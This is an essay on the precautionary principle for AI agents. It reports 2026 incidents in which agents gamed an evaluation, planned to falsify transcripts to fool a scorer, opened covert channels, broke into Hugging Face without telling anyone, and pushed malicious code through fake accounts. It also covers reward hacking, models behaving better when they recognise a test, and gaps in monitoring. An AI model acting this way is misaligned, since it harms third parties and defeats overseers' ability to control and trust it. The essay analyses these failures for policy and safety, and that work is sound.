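# The precautionary principle and unexpected behaviour in AI agents

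## What do "AI agent", "emergent behaviour" and "precautionary principle" mean?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a threat of serious harm can justify protective action before scientists have established the harm. It comes from environmental policy, and its supporters usually argue from past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains the idea with the case of asbestos. Regulators long disregarded its danger because nobody had proved a link with lung disease, and the proof came too late for many people who had breathed it in.

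An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions with tools, with little human direction at each step. Agents have done things that nobody designed or foresaw, and the incidents of 2026 made it a practical question whether to restrict such systems before anyone knows how likely harm is. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which rules that come too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. Precaution is one response to that dilemma, and how much it requires depends on how its terms are defined.

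### Agents and chatbots

Planning a family holiday abroad shows the difference between a chatbot and an AI agent. Kolt (2025) also uses this task to introduce the subject in *Governing AI Agents*. A chatbot, which is a language model that replies to messages, can suggest dates, list hotels and draft a note to the cat-sitter, but the family does the rest. An agent given the same request checks the family calendar for a free week, searches for flights, picks one, pays with a stored card, books a matching hotel and sends the dates to the cat-sitter.

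Suppose the calendar says 04/05 and the agent reads it as 5 April when the family meant 4 May. A chatbot that made this mistake would put the wrong date in a draft, and somebody would probably spot it. The agent books the flight, the hotel and the cat-sitter for the wrong week, and because the bookings all match, nothing looks wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this "history error accumulation", in which later steps reuse an early mistake as if it were correct, and the result can be "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong".

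Even without that effect, long tasks are more likely to fail than short ones. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a failure, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 69-step task slightly less than half the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to calculate that a task can be ln s / ln p steps long if it is to succeed at a rate s. For a 50% success rate, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases that length from about 69 steps to 693. Agents can therefore improve quickly at long tasks through small gains in per-step accuracy.

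Some data fit this simple picture. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that agents' results on one set of research-engineering tasks fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each agent then has a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord leaves open whether the pattern holds for other tasks. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), treats independent compounding only as a useful null model.

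The holiday shows why the independence assumption is doubtful, and so do records of real failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical fault occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. These figures rely on annotation by a language model, and because the sample includes only failed runs, they don't measure how often runs fail.

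The harm an AI agent's error can do depends on the agent's tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that perceive (search the web), those that reason (analyse data) and those that act (send an email, edit a file, move money). A model without action tools can mislead its user, but it cannot delete anything. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though Stein infers use from downloads, so the figures reflect what people install more closely than what agents do. The rise matters because many actions cannot be undone. Stein cites agents in commercial use whose mistakes deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

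There is no sharp line between chatbots and agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and find autonomy in every one, but autonomy comes in degrees. A holiday assistant that asks before each payment is closer to a chatbot than one that can pay without asking, even if both use the same model. Much of the difference comes from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and its loop of action and observation. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so testing the model alone is a poor way to assess the agent.

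### Three senses of "emergent"

One of the seven definitions describes agents as pursuing goals "without their behavior having been specified in advance". People want this from an agent. Nobody tells the holiday agent which flight to take, and it succeeds if it finds a clever connection that the family would never have found. So "emergent" has to mean more than "unspecified" if it is to describe a problem, and writers use the word in three ways.

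In the first sense, the agent did something its designers did not want. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information over the company chat. The agent was logged in as an administrator, and it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

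In the second sense, which is closer to how the word is used in the study of complex systems, behaviour is emergent if it appears in a group of agents but not in single agents. Stein discusses "agent bank runs", in which many financial agents withdraw their owners' money at once. Each agent does what its owner would want, but together they could cause a liquidity crisis. As of March 2026, Stein judged such dangers mostly theoretical.

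In the third sense, which concerns prediction, behaviour is emergent if tests and analysis before release failed to reveal it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

An event can fit any one of these senses without fitting the others. The bank run is a group effect, but researchers have already described it, and each withdrawal is intended. Suppose instead that a developer builds a model to find security flaws, records a mediocre test score, and learns after release that the model is excellent at finding them. The developer intended the ability but failed to predict it, and no group of agents was involved. The renaming of the account was unintended and involved a single agent. It was probably unpredicted too, since Wang and colleagues note that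 no single step in that run is a familiar model error.

Whether anyone predicted a behaviour matters most for policy, because a regulator deciding on a release has only the evidence that exists beforehand. If an agent is known to double-book one trip in 500, ordinary regulation can deal with the fault even though nobody intended it, because the vendor can fix it, insure against it or warn customers. Intention matters more afterwards, when a court asks who is to blame, and the group sense mainly helps testers decide where to look. But a definition based only on lack of prediction would include pleasant surprises, so it is more useful to combine two of the senses and define emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody designed or intended and nobody predicted from the parts of the system or from earlier tests.

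Under this definition, a behaviour can stop counting as emergent once it has been documented. A vendor who now gives an office agent administrator rights cannot fairly claim to be surprised if it renames an account, because a similar case has already been published.

### Where the precautionary principle came from

According to Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "taking care in advance", entered clean-air legislation in the 1960s and 1970s, and the idea reached English-language documents in 1982. *Precautionary principle*, from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, distinguishes it from an older duty to prevent danger, which applies when damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution starts earlier, when knowledge of the damage, its extent or its causes is still incomplete, and "plausible or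 serious indications" are enough for the state to act. International conferences on the North Sea took up the principle in the 1980s, and European Union law later adopted it.

Two texts became the standard references for the precautionary principle. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", gaps in scientific knowledge "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains a statement from 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others whom the network brought together at a conference centre in the United States. The statement goes further than the Rio Declaration, saying that "precautionary measures should be taken" where an activity threatens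 harm, and that the burden of proof (the duty to supply the evidence) falls on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

The Rio Declaration is the usual example of the weak form, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing protective measures. This form requires rather little. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) observe in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, someone who takes no precautions at all still conforms to it, so long as they do not give scientific uncertainty as their reason. For example, a government could decline to cap what AI holiday agents may spend because a cap would cost too much, and still comply with the declaration.

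Wingspread represents the strong form, which restricts an activity until its proponents show that it is safe enough. Ahteensuu (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle in the Risk Management of Modern Biotechnology*, describes the strong form as a demand for certainty that a technology is harmless. No agent could meet that demand, and neither could an ordinary tool such as a kitchen knife. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that reading as a common misconception, because proponents have to show safety only up to some threshold, and the disagreement is about where to set it. For example, the vendor of the holiday agent might have to show that wrong purchases stay below an agreed rate before the agent gets a card. The burden of proof also affects what people learn about risks, since a firm has a reason not to look for harm if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

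### The parts of a precautionary rule

"Weak" and "strong" are rough labels for texts that differ in several ways. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that all versions of the principle share a three-part structure, which Turner and Hartzell set out and apply to Wingspread. The parts are a damage condition, which states what harm counts, a knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence of a link between the activity and the harm is enough, and a remedy. The last column below applies this structure to an office agent like the one that renamed its account.

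| Part | Rio | Wingspread | A rule for one office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to human health or the environment | Unauthorised changes to staff accounts |
| Level of evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | A threat, even if some causes are not established | One recorded precedent, in a simulation |
| Remedy | No postponing of cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent | No write access to the staff directory until the vendor shows that the agent stays within its task |

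Small changes to the entries make a very different rule. Manson's grades of evidence, as Ahteensuu lists them, include threats that are merely possible, those that people suspect and those that a precedent indicates. If bare possibility were enough, the rule in the last column would apply to every agent that can write to the directory, whatever its record. If only catastrophes counted as harm, the rule would not cover renamed accounts. A rule that requires more evidence of a threat applies to fewer of the uncertain cases for which people wanted it, which Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem.

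The remedy can be milder than a ban. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four responses: abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm when it occurs, and repairing it afterwards. For the office agent, these could mean not deploying it, withholding directory access, alerting a person to each account change, or keeping a backup so staff can restore the directory. The German agency's range begins with even milder measures, which aim only to gather information.

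### Risk and deep uncertainty

The knowledge condition depends on how much anyone can know. Decision theory uses "risk" more narrowly than everyday speech does, for cases where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. Suppose an insurer covers lost suitcases. Long records show that airlines lose one in 200, and the average claim is £800, so the expected cost is £4 a suitcase. The insurer faces risk in this sense because it knows the probability of a loss, even though it does not know which suitcases will be lost.

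The same insurer is now asked to cover mistakes by a new holiday agent. It can list some of them, such as a wrong date or a double payment, but there are no long records, and tests on last year's model may not apply to this one. If the error rate could be anything from one trip in 100 to one in 100,000, and each mistake costs £800, the expected cost per trip is somewhere between £8 and less than a penny. That range is too wide to help set a premium. The agent may also make mistakes that nobody has thought to list. For example, nobody would have listed an agent renaming itself after the person it was meant to contact.

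The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes uncertainty, where the outcomes are known but meaningful, precise probabilities are missing, from ignorance, where even the list of outcomes is incomplete. "Deep uncertainty" covers both, because it means that nobody can reliably state the probabilities, or even the possible outcomes. Emergent behaviour falls largely under ignorance, at least until it has happened once. Most decisions about agents fall somewhere between known probabilities and ignorance. Developers have run tests and found some faults, but they have only a vague sense of how likely others are, not a figure precise enough to use in a risk calculation.

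## What unexpected behaviour have AI agents shown?

The best-documented case of unexpected behaviour by AI agents began in May 2026 inside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It ended in July, after the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, and the company did not learn what they had done until a week after the attack ended. Both companies published accounts, and OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' transcripts.

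### From a note in May to an attack in July

According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began on 8 May, when an agent in a training run was given a task that no agent could do. It had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files but had no internet access. It spent a long time looking for a way out, failed, and left a stray file in a store of software packages that many agents shared. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note in the same store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents had found such notes and were adding their own, using the store as a message board.

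OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, but it trains its models to work in teams through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit spread to settings without the tool. By 26 May agents had also used the store to reach the internet. On 26 June agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator rights over it, and on 4 July their heavy traffic brought it down. Engineers rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and evaluations resumed on 7 July.

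The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each names a flaw in a piece of software, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks unintentionally have no solution. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) follows the agents through the five days after a new message board appeared on 8 July. Two of its three investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for ideas, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within hours they had also worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But their instructions allowed them to use only the named flaw,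 and in their written reasoning they referred to a scorer that would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken another route.

Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to make the flags look as if they had been obtained honestly. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would give the other agents some information. This work was unnecessary because OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, and METR's investigators conclude that the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

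The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working login details for Hugging Face accounts and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July agents were reading private data from the company's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined in. They ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's own analysis, reported by Fortune (2026), the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the rest.

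Over those days, about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. METR searched its transcripts for agents that tried to alert a person and found none, though between three and six considered it. One of them wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another described a serious breach at Hugging Face and noted that it had no user to notify.

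### When people noticed

People at OpenAI saw parts of this several times before they understood it.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents went on using message boards in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
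| 5 July | After the outage, responders found that the package store was under an intruder's control | Engineers rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed two days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's internal systems | Staff began to stop the running ExploitGym evaluations |
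| 20 July | Login details among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, and the public on 21 July |

The decision of 27 June stands out, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) leads with it. Responders knew by then that agents were talking to one another and moving through the network. Nobody connected OpenAI's agents with the break-in until 23 days later, which was 69 days after the first note in May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, early signals could have led to a faster response. It adds that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood what the message board meant. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges the company's monitoring inadequate, and that is hard to dispute.

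These dates also affect what counts as emergent. The May board was emergent because nobody had predicted it. The July board hardly was, since staff had already seen agents do the same thing twice, and the evaluation that restarted on 7 July was the one that had produced it in June. The coordinated attack on an outside company was new in July. A rule for what to do when agents open a forbidden channel would have been triggered in late May, long before any harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI has since begun to write such a rule, with severity levels and a response for each.

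### What the later reviews found

Hugging Face published its technical account on 29 July. OpenAI staff spoke about the message board at a security conference on 5 August and dated its origins to 7 May, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and METR released separate reports on 26 August.

For its report, OpenAI's researchers re-examined the written reasoning and outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs, this time knowing what to look for. Cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both increased over the training runs that produced the research model that drove most of the attack. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed roughly constant, but more serious ones, such as those passing data to another agent, had risen sharply.

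Training has sometimes rewarded unexpected behaviour. In one run, an agent had to publish a post on a practice website with a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of parts of the machine it was not meant to use, changed the time, and received a reward for completing the task. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a reward in a way the designers did not intend. The reward made the agent more likely to behave this way again.

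The audit also identified conditions under which agents were more likely to use the board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 22% that no model had ever solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the instructions and software surrounding its commercial products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. That result is preliminary, and OpenAI obtained it on its own models when it already knew which behaviour to prevent, so it is weaker evidence about unexpected behaviour in future than about the behaviour already seen.

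Some of METR's evidence is stronger than the rest. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and saw about 1,300 transcripts. They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, so the counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. But most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. The agents doing the reading made mistakes. For example, one summary of an attempt to slip a malicious change into a Hugging Face repository didn't make clear that the change was deliberately mislabelled. At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, though every case METR found was a small test.

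The finding that no agent warned a human depends on this automated reading. It is still believable, because OpenAI's account of how it found out mentions monitoring alerts but no message from an agent.

### An agent that attacked a real project

OpenAI's procedures cannot explain a similar case in Britain. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with a live internet connection and the model's cyber safeguards off. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic (2026) called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

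In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) replayed the scenario and told the model that the maintainer it was targeting was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, which suggests that the model was not attacking just because it took the maintainer for a character in an exercise. When the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A developer who only asks a model whether an action is wrong can therefore be reassured by the answer, even though the model's agents will take that action.

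The transcripts from OpenAI show the same mismatch. METR found that agents often described the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and sometimes questioned its ethics, but rarely changed course. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent, however, called the attack malicious and stayed out. During the mass break-in, one agent also asked the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to a dataset, and another vetoed the email as social engineering.

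In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, which is encouraging. But their outputs also more often included statements that the models were in a test. They may have attacked less partly because they recognised the test, and the lower rate doesn't directly measure how they would behave outside one.

### Agents in groups

Two studies from November 2026 looked at how AI agents behave around other agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks to find out why teams can act less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams checked less than single agents did and more often ignored or deflected problems.

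A little arithmetic shows how extra agents can make a check less reliable. Suppose a lone agent checks a risky step nine times in ten, so that the check is missing in 10% of cases. Now give the step to five agents, each of which checks only three times in ten because the others might. If they decide independently, nobody checks in 0.7⁵ of cases, or about 17%. The team beats the lone agent only if each member still checks at least 37% of the time. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

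Srinivasan and colleagues also tried remedies. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. These two remedies make it clear who is responsible for the problem or what the job requires, and they require few resources.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for different people. They simulated four settings where users shared a resource, and compared giving each user their own agent with having a single agent serve everybody. The group as a whole did worse with separate agents.

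This can happen even if every agent is loyal and competent. Suppose ten users share a computer, and an extra job is worth £5 to the user who runs it but slows the machine, which costs each of the ten £1. An agent that serves only that user would run the job, because the user gains £4 overall, but an agent that serves all ten would not, because the group loses £5. If every user's agent runs one extra job, each user gains £5 from their own job and loses £10 from the slowdown. None of these agents has a fault for a vendor to fix, and each would have seemed helpful if tested on its own.

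Neither study describes what happened at OpenAI very well. METR noticed almost no free-riding on the message board. Agents shared their discoveries, warned one another of dangers and worked on problems that could not help their own tasks. They cooperated well towards a goal that nobody responsible for them had approved. The incident resembles the study of teams in one respect, since none of the roughly 700 agents involved took on the job of telling a human. Both studies used constructed tasks or simulations, so they show how groups of agents can go wrong but not how often they do in real work.

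### Misalignment or negligence?

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, appeared on 21 September 2026 and deals with the Hugging Face incident. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that three conditions researchers had long warned about came together in a real system that summer: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

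The panel accepts that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and calls this the immediate lesson. It is more worried that agents can acquire their own goals through the way developers now train them, and can then knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, which it defines as people no longer being able to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. It also refuses to take that uncertainty as a sign that control will last. This reasoning is close to that of the Rio Declaration, although the panel makes no recommendations and only reviews options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

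In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject this framing. In their view, the system did what its makers built it to do. OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They argue that calling this misalignment shifts the blame from a company to a model. They add that liability for corporate misconduct is already enough reason to act, and does not depend on contested claims about catastrophe.

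Much of the record supports them. OpenAI set impossible tasks, ran the agents without its usual safeguards, connected them all to one shared store and let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. But "what it was built to do" goes too far. The instructions permitted one route to the flag, and the agents took others and wrote that they were doing so. That conduct was misaligned in the plain sense that the agents pursued a goal against the limits set by those responsible, whether or not the company was also careless. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first treated the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that misaligned strategies for hard tasks had driven it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

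Researchers disagree partly about the agents' motives. METR's analysis agents labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and a wish to help peers in 21. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. The UN panel's brief goes further, describing agents as willingly risking their own reward for the group. Tucker and colleagues object that the agents' text is only a plausible continuation of the training data and the context, and that nobody should read intentions into it. The panel states that it uses words like "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, but the critics think it departs from this usage when it writes about willing sacrifice.

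They are right to be cautious about altruism and excitement, but the text is still useful as evidence. Agents that wrote about falsifying transcripts went on to build tools for it, and dozens of other agents used those tools. A monitor who had read those passages would have had useful warning, whatever the passages reveal about a mind. The conduct can also be described without a theory of motive. The agents used forbidden channels, entered another company's systems, put false labels on malicious changes and alerted nobody.

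Motives matter more for predicting what agents will do. METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. If that is accurate, human reviewers could still catch such agents. But METR cannot rule out that its machine readers missed the worst passages of the agents' reasoning, in which case the next group of agents might be much harder to catch.

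The two readings support different precautionary measures. On the negligence reading, the precautionary principle adds little. The danger from these agents was foreseeable after 27 June at the latest, so the older duty to prevent foreseeable danger already covers the case. A court could ask whether a careful company would have stopped the evaluation, without estimating the odds of disaster. The prospect of paying damages would also give other companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

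Tucker and colleagues quote the UN panel on several limits of liability, including the difficulty of proving causation and losses too large for one firm to cover. Losses that large weaken a firm's incentive to prevent the worst harms. A one-in-a-thousand chance of £100 billion in damage has an expected cost of £100 million. A firm that could pay at most £10 billion before going bankrupt faces only £10 million of that, so it has reason to spend too little on prevention. The Hugging Face case was easier because the victim was identifiable and a rich company came forward.

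If the panel is right, better security would have protected Hugging Face in July but would not remove the tendency that training had strengthened. The same model could encounter a different weakness elsewhere, and nobody can say how likely that is. This uncertainty is a case for precaution in the proper sense, which would mean limiting how long agents run, how many run together and what they can reach, even if the developer has a clean record.

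Which reading is right depends largely on whether a careful developer would have seen the same behaviour. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that an agent's environment strongly affects its behaviour. Carelessness at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, because the British case involved another company's model and a public safety-testing body. But that test also combined a live internet connection with disabled safeguards. Neither incident shows what the same agents would have done in a well-secured environment. Without that evidence, a regulator has reason to enforce ordinary standards of care and to restrict the most permissive set-ups first.

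## Can testing tell us how likely such behaviour is?

If developers could measure how often an agent will break into someone else's computers, the case for precaution would be much weaker, because a regulator could multiply that rate by the damage and set fees, caps or duties to match. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) doubt that anyone can do this reliably for many AI risks, because the historical evidence is thin, models change quickly, and behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict behaviour in use. They would rather have governments limit how far harm can spread, which doesn't require probabilities. But developers can run an agent through thousands of tests before release and use simple statistics to work out how much a good result proves.

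### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs an agent on n tasks and sees no failures. Let p be the agent's true failure rate, and assume that every run fails with this same probability, whatever happens in the other runs. The chance of a completely clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, statisticians usually ask how high it could be before a clean record would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

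(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. So after n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three".

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 a day |
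| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 a day |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 every ten days |

Ten thousand clean runs are therefore consistent with up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot establish that. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks, which is 100 times a day at this volume, would still pass all 10,000 tests 37% of the time.

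Whether such a bound is good enough depends on how much harm each failure does. A vendor could insure against 300 wrong holiday bookings a day, which at £800 each would cost £240,000, or 24p a task. But 300 break-ins a day at other companies would be intolerable, and a regulator might want a bound of one in ten million or lower. Establishing that bound takes about 30 million runs without a failure. If a run lasts an hour and the developer can do 10,000 at once, the testing takes 125 days. So testing can establish ordinary reliability, but putting a low enough bound on rare disasters soon takes an impractical number of runs, even if the tests are ideal.

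### Why agents don't fit the formula

The formula holds only if the tests have the same mix of tasks as real use. If an agent does a million tasks a day, 1% of them are of a kind no tester thought of, and it fails one in 100 of those, that is 100 failures a day. Yet the developer could run 30 million tests of the other kinds without seeing any of these failures.

Small differences can matter as much as new kinds of task. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the models and estimated how the chance of a harmful answer changed. Phi-4, a small language model, had an estimated chance of less than one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. These were single questions to a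 chatbot, and an agent's circumstances can vary in many more ways.

Tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about outside evaluators, who until recently often saw only the finished model shortly before release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during development, before any test of a finished model could have caught it.

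Estimating the likelihood is also difficult because models increasingly recognise tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that placed Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark. An evaluator who had seen only the second figure would have underestimated the cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial environment, so this factor may not carry over to other tasks.

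*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses similar evidence from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which used tools for reading the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model found signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and linked them to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

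How much recognition weakens the evidence depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised a random 43% of 10,000 tests and always behaved well in those, the other 5,700 would still count, and the bound would rise only from 300 failures a day to about 530. But if it recognised exactly the tests that offer a temptation, the clean record would be almost no evidence of how it responds to temptation in real use. This second case is a serious worry because obvious traps are probably the easiest tests to recognise. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that, in the disagreement over the British incident, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute differ over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test.

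Runs that influence one another break the assumption of independence. A developer might split 10,000 runs into ten batches of 1,000 and let the agents in each batch share a message board, as OpenAI's did. If each batch then behaves or goes wrong as a whole, the developer has only ten independent trials. When all ten are clean, solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that a batch goes wrong. The failures would also arrive together. An average of 300 a day over a year could mean 364 days with none and one day with about 110,000, which would be far harder to contain.

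Test results also go out of date when the model changes. Four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, peralice published results showing that models often kept cheating even when they were obviously in a test. Those results fit Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without the added line and 53% with it. Strictly, a developer who wants the one-in-ten-million bound needs 30 million new runs for every version, unless there is good reason to think the old results still apply.

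Finally, reviewers can miss failures. If they catch only a fraction d of them, a clean record bounds the rate at 3/(dn). If they catch one in ten, the 300 a day becomes 3,000. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case that was missed at first. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and disclosed three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. In August it found transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth case, from January. A much wider scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

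The wider scan is reassuring, but it doesn't establish how often such behaviour occurs. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second because the larger set includes huge numbers of runs with little opportunity to break into anything. The lower rate averages over a broad mix of tests and training runs, so the higher one is more relevant to someone about to connect a security agent to the internet.

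### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Since nobody can run enough clean tests to rule out a catastrophe, developers combine several kinds of evidence. In its detailed *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and direct assessment of them. It also presents arguments about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and about safeguards that might stop misalignment from doing harm. Anthropic gives its conclusion as a verbal rating. The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

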